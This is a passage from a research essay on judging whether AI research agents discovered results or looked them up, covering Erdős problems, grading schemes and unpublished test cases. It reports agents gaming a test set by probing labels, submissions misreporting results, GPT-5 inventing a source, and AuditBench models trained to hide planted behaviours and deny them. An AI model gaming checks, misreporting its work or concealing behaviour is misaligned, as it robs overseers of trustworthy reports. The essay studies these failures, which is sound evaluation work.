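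Prime Intellect found that no run had produced a fundamentally new method and that all the winning ingredients resembled ones in the literature. The models also had different training cutoffs, so some had read papers that others hadn't. The company deliberately kept this difference and considers it acceptable because most of the models found similar ideas anyway. That overlap suggests that reading later papers can't explain most of the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which closed only 8% of the distance to the record. But all the models had read the literature, so the overlap doesn't show that any of them would have found those ideas without it.

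Whether that counts against the agents depends on what they remembered. An agent that knows averaging a model's parameters near the end of training can help, and tests whether it helps here, is using a general technique, as run B did. An agent that remembers the settings from a record-breaking submission is closer to run D. Either kind of memory could explain why the winning ingredients resemble the literature.

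The agents' experiments are more informative than the ingredients of their recipes, because the experimenting, at least, doesn't seem to come from memory. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Claude Opus 5 retuned a setting after other parts of the recipe had changed and beat its own best result. These results depended on the recipe each agent had built by then, so the agents are unlikely to have read them anywhere. The weaker models often found the same ideas but dropped them after one unlucky run or a bug of their own.

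The removal set should also include the fact that a better method existed. The agents had this information from the start, whereas the people who set the records had to find it out. It gives an agent a reason to keep going after a week of failed experiments, even if the agent remembers nothing about the method itself.

### Renumbering the heads in run D

For run D, making the remembered answer wrong is easier than unlearning it. In a standard language model, each attention head in a layer adds its contribution to a shared total, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. An evaluator can therefore shuffle the heads within each layer, along with their parameters, without changing the model's behavior. The model still counts 58 pieces of fruit in March, but it now does so with, say, heads 2 and 7.

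An agent that remembers the month paper will probably patch heads 4 and 9 first and find that this has no effect. If it reports those heads anyway, it was reciting the paper's answer. If it tries other heads and arrives at 2 and 7, it found them by experiment, and the evaluator can give it credit. The evaluator should also note which heads the agent tried first, since an agent with no memory of the paper has no reason to begin with 4 and 9.

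Shuffling changes only the numbers. The agent may still remember the mechanism and use it to decide what to look for and when to stop. The task was to find the mechanism, so even an agent that finds the right heads in the shuffled model may have taken the main part of its answer from the paper.

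## Legitimate uses of the literature that the test gets wrong

Blocked pages and memory checks help an evaluator catch an agent that relied on a published answer. But it is sometimes a mistake to fail such a run, because the evaluator asked the agent to rely on one or any competent researcher would have done so. Other runs pass even though the agent investigated very little.

### Tasks that ask for a search

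BrowseComp is the clearest case of a false fail. Its questions give clues to a fact that is on the web but hard to find. An agent couldn't find the fact if nobody had published it, so every correct run fails the test, however skilful the search. Yet Han and colleagues recommend BrowseComp for search agents, because people mainly use these agents to find current information or research a topic in depth.

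The mistake is in what the evaluator removes. The answer to a BrowseComp question appears both on the pages that report the fact and in copies of the benchmark that pair the question with its answer. The evaluator should remove only the copies, as Anthropic did when it reran flagged BrowseComp solutions. The evaluator can then test whether the search would have succeeded if nobody had posted the answer key, which is a sensible thing to test in a search agent.

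Searching the literature is also a research skill that evaluators can test separately. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a description of a research problem taken from a published paper, without the paper's solution. The agent searches work that appeared at least three months before that paper and submits a ranked list of up to ten items. It scores well if the list includes the work that the paper built on, with the most important items near the top. Across 476 computer-science problems, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, scored 0.284 out of 1. It found at least one of the right papers for 72.3% of the problems, but found three or more for only 32.1% of the problems that had at least three.

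Everything the agent has to find here has been published, but it could still cheat by looking up the later paper's reference list. The date cutoff keeps that list out of the search results, though Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for what a model remembers.

### Conventions that nobody could work out

Some tasks depend on choices that even a very able agent can't derive from the task. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 professional tasks built around such choices. In one, the agent has to calculate the cost of a product from the prices of its parts. The right total depends on in-house rules: overhead is 12% and applies again at each level of assembly, and a part with no listed price counts as free. The rules are in a reference document of a few kilobytes, which the task's instructions don't mention. The instructions tell the agent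 to follow common conventions if it finds no specification.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 attempts (68%) with the document and none of 75 without it. An evaluator who put the document in the removal set would therefore fail all 51 successes.

The agent's score of zero without the document could reflect ignorance or inability. On three of the tasks the agent also failed every attempt with the document, so those tasks don't show what the document contributed. On the other twelve it passed 51 of 60 attempts with the document and none without. That difference must come from not knowing the in-house rules, because no amount of skill reveals that a company charges 12% overhead and not 15%. The agent seems to have needed the document's facts and not its teaching. When the researchers changed three of the rules in the costing document to plausible wrong ones, the agent failed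 all five attempts. On a different task, they cut the document to a quarter of its length, keeping the rules but dropping the explanations and worked examples, and the agent still passed every time.

Some of the documents also supply algorithms that are hard to write from scratch, such as a particular method for estimating how much a share price varies. An agent could work these out with enough time and skill, so if it fails without the documents, it may have lacked either the rules they contain or the ability to write the algorithm. Giving the agent the rules but not the algorithm would help to distinguish these explanations.

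Tian and colleagues decline to claim that their results separate knowledge from ability, and one of their experiments shows why. A second agent, running on Qwen3.6-Plus, failed all five attempts at each of two tasks even with the document. When the researchers put the rules and the data into an ordinary conversation, the same model stated every rule correctly and got the right result 20 times out of 20. It knew the rules and could do the calculation, so the agent probably failed at finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

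An agent may need a paper for a convention without taking the specific answer from it, and the test can wrongly fail that agent. Suppose a head counts as responsible in the month paper only if patching it removes at least 20% of the error. An agent rerun without access to the paper might set the threshold at 10% and report a third head. It would lose marks despite finding the same mechanism, which would make the paper look necessary. The evaluator can prevent this by stating the threshold in the task.

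### A published result as one input

Nearly all research starts from earlier results, and tests of discovery differ in how many of them the agent gets. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts a system that has all of known mathematics and must go beyond it with a hypothetical "MathZero" that gets only the foundations and must rediscover the rest. The counterfactual availability test is close to the first case, since it removes only one answer and its traces. But it can be hard to separate a published result from the answer.

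One of Paul Erdős's problems, number 750 on a website that lists them, shows how fine the line can be. A partial version of it concerns networks of points joined by lines. It asks for a network that needs infinitely many colours if joined points must differ, but in which any m points include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no lines between them, where ε is some small number. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of researchers' reports on using that model, GPT-5 found a 1982 paper on a slightly different question. The paper proves that in some such networks, at least (1 − ε)m of any m points can be divided into two groups with no lines inside either group. GPT-5 then pointed out, without being asked, that the larger group contains at least half of those points, and

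(1 − ε)m / 2 ≥ (1/2 − ε)m

which settles the question. If the evaluator regards the 1982 theorem as the answer in other words, the run fails. If only the statement about unjoined points counts as the answer, the theorem is an ordinary input and the run passes. The paper did nearly all the work, but a search engine could not have supplied the last step.

*Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) describes an easier case. The researchers gave an AI system a mathematical problem they had chosen because the literature didn't cover it. While working, the system searched the web and found posts in which one of the researchers had discussed the problem, along with earlier papers on related questions. The posts contained no solutions, and the papers supplied only definitions and background. The system used a good deal of published material, but its searches would pass the test wherever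 an evaluator reasonably drew the line.

The mathematician Terence Tao has spoken of a problem's "degree of contamination" with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe this as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it saw in training. Towards the other, it combines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that it is often hard to judge where a solution falls.

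### Finding a forgotten proof

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed on the same website that Problem 339 seemed too easy to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT, which told him where to find a solution. Finding it by hand would have been slow, because Erdős and a co-author had posed the problem in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, went on to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven.

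Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, because GPT-5 had found references that already solved the problems. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the posts disappeared.

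Judged as GPT-5's own proofs, these solutions fail the test completely. But the searches were useful, and some were difficult. The solution to Problem 1043 was a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and a published review of that paper had overlooked it. Most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so the researchers could check it.

The best reply is that each of these runs produced two answers: a proof that somebody had published decades earlier, and the statement that a particular paper solves a particular problem, which the people keeping the list didn't know. If the second is the specific answer, the searches pass the test, because they didn't depend on anybody having already connected the paper to the problem. Weil's mistake was to announce these connections as if they were proofs.

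Mathematicians now separate such cases. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems that the website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, sorted the 13 meaningful correct answers into four classes:

| Class | What happened | Problems | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first known solution | 2 | Passes, unless an earlier solution turns up |
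| Partial AI solution | Aletheia found the first known solution to one part | 3 | Passes for that part, with the same condition |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia solved the problem, and people later found a solution in the literature | 3 | Passes if the model didn't remember the published solution |
| Literature identification | Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution | 5 | Fails as a proof, passes as a search |

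Independent rediscovery is the hardest class to be sure of. Feng and colleagues read the logs and found no direct copying, but they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces work from its training data without crediting it. Problem 397 is a variant of a 2012 selection problem for China's mathematical olympiad team, which the model could easily have seen. News reports can also put a result in the wrong class. Scientific American reported that Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that answers Problem 1089, but Feng and colleagues list that problem as a rediscovery whose published solution people found afterwards.

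The classification can change as people search further. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions but ended with five, and they call their classification an upper bound on novelty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gives the count as four. It also reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof by GPT-5.2 for Problem 333 and announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found that solution earlier in the month.

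### Searching before starting

Barreto responded by asking everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature. Researchers expect this of each other, since it saves work and prevents false claims of novelty. But on a rediscovery task, an agent that searches first is likely to find the paper and fail the test, as in run A, while one that skips the search may pass. An evaluator who chose agents by this test would be rewarding them for neglecting the literature.

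Besides preventing duplication, searching gives agents material to build on. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a field or topic, access to papers and computing tools, and no scientific ideas. The agents chose their problems from the literature they had collected, borrowed techniques from it and extended its results. They also set aside some of their findings when a search showed that somebody had already published them. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that calling a result new can only mean that a search of the accessible literature didn't find it.

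The best reply is a blocked rerun, in which an agent can search first without spoiling the task. Adamczewski and Bloom do something similar for problems that were open when they chose them. Their agents have no internet access but get the text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. (A similar collection made no difference to accuracy on another set of conjectures, so current agents may not be making much use of it.)

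Empty search results in a blocked rerun could also hurt an agent's performance by implying that nobody knows the answer. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it this about a problem, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. The evaluator could tell the agent in some reruns that the question has an answer, and leave this out in others.

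### Runs that pass too easily

Under the agent reading, an agent that copies the answer can still pass if it could have solved the task unaided, which is the preemption problem again. This is probably common on some benchmarks. Han and colleagues' agents scored about the same on GPQA with and without search, so an agent that copied a GPQA answer could often have worked it out unaided.

A lucky guess can pass the test under either reading. An agent that hears about the month error might guess, without running any experiments, that the model adds the month's number. It could make the same guess if the paper had never been published.

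GPT-5 came close to a real example when the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it for the smallest number of checks that a type of error-correcting code needs for a network of n points. The minimum is n/2, rounded down. A simple random construction shows that about n checks are enough, and it is natural to guess that no code can do better. GPT-5 kept giving this guess as the answer, with faulty proofs. Its responses even included a false claim that one of the two had asked the question on a website and received that answer. If the guess had been right, a grader who checked only the number would have given GPT-5 full marks.

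A third false pass is a variant of run C in which the agent knows the published result before it finishes its experiments and stops as soon as they agree with it. Suppose each version of a noisy experiment points to the right heads 40% of the time and to wrong ones otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the answer and accepts the first clear result will be right 40% of the time. One that knows the answer and can try up to five versions will get a match 92% of the time. Its transcript then contains a real experiment that supports the right heads, and a hasty evaluator might strike out the paper but leave the experiment in. The evaluator also has to strike out the decision to stop there, because it came from the paper. It is a warning sign if the agent would have kept experimenting after a different result, or if it discarded a string of results before the match.

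### How far the repairs go

Most of the false fails come from a removal set that doesn't suit the task. The evaluator can avoid them by deciding, before any agent starts, what the task is meant to measure and what counts as part of the answer. Ding and colleagues, for example, set each problem's cutoff and grade the later paper's references before the agent starts, and the agent sees neither the paper nor the grades.

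Boundaries set in advance won't cover every case. Few evaluators would have foreseen a theorem like the one from 1982, from which the answer follows in one line. When such a case comes up, someone who doesn't know which agent produced the run should decide it, and the decision should apply to every run.

Preferring the method reading deals with copying by an able agent and, as long as the evaluator treats stopping as a step, with experiments that stop at a known result. It doesn't help with lucky guesses, for which the evaluator has to check separately whether the run's own evidence supports its conclusion.

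Requiring agents to disclose their sources would make run A much easier to handle. An agent that writes "a published paper explains this error, and here is its explanation" is being honest and useful, but one that presents the explanation as its own discovery misleads the reader. Human authors already make such disclosures. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that AI helped with the literature search.

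Disclosure works only if it is penalised less than hiding. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who said nothing, and they argue that penalising disclosure leads to concealment. Agents could also learn to hide their sources if developers train them on scores that fall whenever they name one. A disclosed lookup should therefore never score below a hidden one.

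An agent also can't disclose a source it doesn't recognise as one. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged GPT-5's faulty arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same bound, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned him, but GPT-5 Pro named his paper when asked about the question in a fresh conversation. Evaluators therefore still need the transcript and the memory checks.

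### Four grades

A single pass or fail can't represent much of this, so evaluators would do better to use four grades:

- **Independent:** the agent reached the specific answer without getting any part of it from a published source. It may have used general methods and background facts.
- **Assisted:** a published source supplied part of the answer, or a strong hint, and the agent's own work supplied the rest.
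- **Looked up:** the answer came from a source that states it, whether the agent found that source on the web or remembered it from training.
- **Undetermined:** the evidence doesn't show which of the other grades applies.

The four invented runs, and some others, would get these grades:

| Run | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | Looked up | The agent copied the month paper's explanation |
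| Run B | Independent | The papers it read supplied only a general technique |
| Run C | Independent | The agent had written down its answer before it opened the paper, and the comparison changed nothing |
| Run D | Looked up | The agent remembered the heads, and its experiments only confirmed them |
| An agent that learns the heads from a blog post and works out the mechanism itself | Assisted | Part of the specific answer came from the post |
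| GPT-5 on Problem 339 | Looked up | It found a published solution, which was still a useful result |
| GPT-5's proof for the codes | Undetermined | The proof matches Alon's, but GPT-5 reached it only after several failed attempts |

We can grade run D with confidence only because we know from the example what the agent remembered. A real evaluator would have to grade it "undetermined" unless the transcript and the memory checks together supported "looked up".

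The grades reflect where an answer came from, not how good the research was. A lucky guess counts as independent, so the evaluator also has to check the evidence. Run D deserves some credit for its experiments, since an agent that tests what it remembers is less likely to repeat a paper's mistake.

More grades also mean more disagreements between reviewers, particularly over what counts as a strong hint, and an evaluator who is short of time could mark every difficult case "undetermined". Publishing all four counts limits these problems. If 100 correct runs include 40 independent, 15 assisted, 25 looked up and 20 undetermined, then between 40% and 60% were independent. Reporting only the 60% would assume that all 20 undetermined runs were independent.

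### When only the result matters

There is a good case for ignoring the test when someone just needs a correct result. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a result matters if it is correct, new and useful, and that people can check this without knowing who or what produced it. They imagine agents curing cancer after someone types a one-line request, and point out that few people outside research would ask who typed it. Similarly, a company whose product contains the month error wants the right explanation. Run A provides it in minutes, while run B needs a long series of experiments. Run A is the best of the four for that company, and it would be a mistake to fail it.

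But in a rediscovery task nobody needs the result, and the score is useful only for predicting how the agent would do on open questions. Suppose two agents each get 80 of 100 tasks right, but one looked up 70 of its answers while the other worked out 70 independently. The company with the month error could use either, but a laboratory with an unexplained error should choose the second. If it can, the laboratory should first try both agents on a case with no published answer.

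## Trying the method on cases with no published answer

In an unpublished case, the evaluator knows the answer to the task, but it hasn't appeared anywhere the agent could look or in anything it could have been trained on. The condition in the counterfactual availability test, that the answer was never published, already holds, so the evaluator doesn't have to imagine it or block copies of the answer.

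The test concerns one solution to one task. A set of unpublished cases measures transfer, which is how well a method or an agent does across a class of tasks, so it can't replace the test.

To try "the same method" on a new case, the evaluator also has to describe the method more generally than the method reading does. For example, "patch one head after another until the error disappears" can be tried on a different error in a different model, but "patch heads 4 and 9 in layer 14" is useless there. If the description is as loose as "run experiments", though, almost any two investigations count as using the same method. The evaluator should therefore write the description before choosing the new cases.

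### Four combinations

Suppose that a second model subtracts wrongly whenever a sentence mentions a colour. The evaluator has found the heads responsible and told nobody. An agent's solution to the month error can pass or fail the test, and the agent's method can succeed or fail on the colour error:

| Month error, published | Colour error, unpublished | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Succeeds | Run B patches one head after another, and the same procedure finds the heads behind the colour error |
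| Passes | Fails | An agent lists the error for all twelve months, sees that it equals the month's number, and uses that clue to find the heads. Colours have no numbers, so a list of errors gives it no clue |
| Fails | Succeeds | An agent always searches first and experiments only if it finds nothing. It copies the month paper, but it has to investigate the colour error and does so successfully |
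| Fails | Fails | An agent only ever searches, so it copies the month paper and has no answer for the colour error |

The agent in the second row solved the month error. Its method relied on a lucky feature of that problem, as plenty of good research does. The agent still deserves credit for the solution, but because the method failed on colours, we shouldn't expect much from it on other problems.

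In the third row, the agent's success on colours shows that it can investigate, but its explanation of the month error still came from the paper.

### Borrowing a question before the paper appears

Researchers often know an answer for months before they publish it, and during that time an evaluator can test an agent on the question. Kirgis and colleagues call this design shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study. Their agents failed on two unpublished questions.

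Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first is whether researchers can measure a language model's personality traits and adjust each one separately by changing the model's parameters. The second is how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data before anyone has the correct answers. The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

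The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, a separate GPU allowance, and full access to the web. The paper on personality traits got 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the paper on the alarm got 1, a "strong reject".

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the graders thought these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on them after small tests, often on data they had made up. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. A rediscovery task could have hidden this weakness, because an agent that remembered the published conclusion would have known which idea to keep.

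The 95% interval for two failures in two attempts includes success rates of up to 84%. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A fault in the software running the agents forced it to restart their sessions 19 times, but a further run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, had many of the same problems. A conference grade is a stricter measure than reaching the right finding, so these grades can't be compared with scores on *FIRE-Bench*.

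The researchers also relied a lot on their own judgement when choosing the questions and reading the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that their known views on self-improving AI could have influenced how they did the research. They want to add collaborators who disagree with them and plan to repeat the evaluations regularly.

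In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used questions that nobody had answered. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each would have to establish to succeed. A grading model checked each agent's paper, code and logs against the relevant list. These follow-ups aren't unpublished cases in the sense used here, because there is no known answer to compare the agent's answer with.

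None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met every condition. This result exaggerates the scientific failure, because a submission had to pass every item, and 128 had inadequate files or records while 83 missed the scientific targets. More worryingly, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent's paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that contradicted the evidence.

Lee and colleagues left the web open because the scientists knew of no published counterpart to their proposals. This is sensible, but experts can miss a paper, as happened with some Erdős problems. An evaluator should still check successful transcripts for a published counterpart.

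### Planting something for the agent to find

An evaluator who can't get an unpublished answer from someone else can create one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

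An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each target model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a grading model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

Grading is much easier here than in a shadow evaluation because the evaluator planted the answer. The evaluator can also plant a new behaviour whenever an old one becomes known. But planting only settles what the model does. Someone who trains a model to subtract wrongly when a sentence mentions a colour knows where the behaviour came from, but not which heads produce it. To set a task like the month error, the evaluator would still have to find those heads.

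Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow training of this kind can leave recognisable traces inside a model. The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group's behaviours are more like the faults that arise naturally.

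Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and their training data, and their paper describes all 14 behaviours in a table. Other researchers can therefore test new tools on the same models, but the answers are no longer secret. Each behaviour appears in four of the 56 models. An agent that remembered the table could beat the best tool without questioning any of the models, because submitting ten of the 14 descriptions at random would be right 71% of the time.

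Human auditors have this problem sooner than agents do, because they can't repeat the exercise once they learn what was hidden in a model. An agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, so it can repeat the exercise until a developer trains a new model on the published list.

### Taking a method to a new setting

Shadow evaluations and planted behaviours test an agent, which can work differently on each case. An evaluator can also keep the method fixed and apply it in a setting other than the one it was developed in. This test is closer to the method reading, while a shadow evaluation is closer to the agent reading.

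Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did this with methods that agents had invented. The agents' problem was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (accuracy with the method − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

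Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

The first setting was chat, where a model has to predict which of two replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97.

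The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where a model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but couldn't add or remove components. Without that rule, someone could have redesigned a method until it worked, and the result would have measured the redesigned version instead of the agent's original method.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still did about twice as well as the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on coding. It relies on the strong model's judgements before training, which are much less accurate for code. So the second method, like the one in the second row of the table, worked where the agents developed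 it and failed elsewhere.

The chat figure also needs caution. The agents could submit results to the chat test set as often as they liked, so the highest score may partly reflect luck. Some agents repeatedly tried new random starting points and kept the best, and some worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. The 0.94 on mathematics is reassuring, since the agents hadn't developed the method there.

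The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. In Anthropic's shorter account, this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it used a different one, which had recovered 0.78 on chat. So we can't tell from this trial whether the 0.97 method would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they got poor signals from the production model because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences.

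A new dataset is more likely to expose shortcuts than new questions of the same kind, which would not have been a sufficient check. In mathematics, agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so a model could score well without learning anything from the weak model. Such shortcuts also worked on test questions that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training questions.

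Giving agents several benchmarks from the start seems to help their methods generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents tried to correct ten faults in language models, with three to five benchmarks for each. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

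### Splitting a gap into its causes

Unpublished cases are most useful alongside published ones, because the difference in scores can help to show how much an agent relies on published answers. Take an invented agent that attempts 40 published cases with the web open, the same 40 in blocked reruns, and 40 unpublished cases:

| Cases | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published, answer available | 28 of 40 | 70% |
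| The same cases, answer blocked | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Unpublished | 18 of 40 | 45% |

The agent scores 25 points lower on unpublished cases than on published ones. Blocking access to the answers on the published cases accounts for 20 of those points. The other five could come from remembered answers, which blocking doesn't remove, or from the unpublished cases being harder. These effects could also partly cancel, since the difference would still be five points if memory added 15 points on the published cases but those cases were 10 points harder. If the block missed some copies of the answers, the five points also include some of the benefit of being able to find them.

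With 40 cases of each kind, these figures are rough. The 95% interval for the 25-point gap is

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.25 ± 0.21

or about 4 to 46 points. The agent very probably does worse on unpublished cases, but the gap could be trivial or enormous.

The 20-point drop is a little more certain, because each case is compared with itself. If the agent lost eight cases when the answer was blocked and gained none, the interval is about 8 to 32 points. If it lost twelve and gained four, the drop is the same but the interval is about 1 to 39. The five-point difference is almost uninformative, since its interval runs from −17 to 27.

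Kirgis and colleagues had two cases. The evaluator would need about 176 of each kind to estimate the 25-point gap to within 10 points either way. The evaluator would need about 1,560 blocked published cases, and as many unpublished ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference the size of the last five points.

An easier option is to add a third group of cases, published after the model's training cutoff, and block their answers as well. The agent can't remember these, so if it solves 50% of them, memory is an unlikely explanation for the five points. Epoch AI's test used a recent technique for the same reason. The new group has to be as difficult as the others, though, which is hard to arrange.

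### Matching the cases

A small difference in difficulty is enough to produce the five-point gap. Suppose the agent solves 75% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones when it has no access to the answer. If the published set has 20 of each, it solves 20 of 40. If the unpublished set has 16 easy and 24 hard cases, it solves 18 of 40. These results match the table, even though the agent remembered none of the answers.

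The evaluator can rate the difficulty of every case in advance and compare cases with similar ratings, as Wang and colleagues did in *FIRE-Bench* for papers from before and after the training cutoff. They assigned the ratings without reference to how agents had performed, because otherwise any case an agent fails will start to look hard. Raters should also see only the task, because the discovery that the model adds the month's number seems easier than it was once they know about it.

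Ratings cover only the kinds of difficulty that somebody thought of. *FIRE-Bench* also has ten tasks drawn from published papers outside its main subject, on computer vision and the analysis of neural networks. The three agents tested on them averaged below 25 out of 100, compared with 31.9 to 41.9 on the main set. Some of the trouble came from setting up external datasets and from heavier computation. Changing the subject lowered scores by at least 7 to 17 points, even though the answers to both sets were public.

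Unpublished cases can also differ from published ones in less obvious ways. Journals and conferences prefer clear findings, so unpublished answers may be messier. Kirgis and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing papers already headed to a conference, but they also needed authors willing to spend days on grading. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* proposed studies that they thought worth publishing but hadn't carried out, perhaps because they lacked time or because the studies were difficult.

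The known answer may also be wrong. A published finding has usually been reviewed and sometimes replicated, while an unpublished one may rest on one team's work. If the evaluator attributes the colour error to the wrong heads, an agent that finds the right ones gets no credit. When the two disagree on an unpublished case, the evaluator should therefore recheck both answers.

All of these cases also have someone who can grade them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about research tasks that people judge badly. One proposal is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. People would have to predict whether it does, because they can't directly measure performance on those tasks. A good record on cases with no published answer would make it more plausible that the skill carries over, but wouldn't confirm it.

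### How cases get used up

An unpublished case loses its value as a test once the answer is published. The paper on personality traits is now public, so an agent with web access could find it, and future models will probably train on it. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the logs for the other paper, which was still private, but they published its research question and the grader's detailed criticisms of the agent's attempt. A later agent could use these to avoid the same mistakes.

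Wang and colleagues, who measured leaks in medical benchmarks, want evaluators to control access strictly and forbid people to redistribute the questions. This protects the cases but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish a few examples and the full scoring procedure, keep the other cases private, and release old cases when new ones replace them.

Even unpublished cases become less reliable as a test each time a developer uses scores on them to choose between agents or methods, because some of the winner's advantage will be luck on those particular cases. The study of the ten faults handles this well. Its researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, and from then on treated it as part of the selection. For the final test, they used simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice and were designed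 to provoke bad behaviour.

Evaluators could also compare an agent's results before and after a paper is published, which they have rarely done. An evaluator who knows when a paper will appear could run an agent on its question ten times in the week before and ten times after search engines have indexed it, with the same model and budget. The question would be equally hard both times, and the model couldn't have learned the answer in training. The first ten runs would show how often the agent succeeds without the published answer, and the evaluator wouldn't need to block any web pages.
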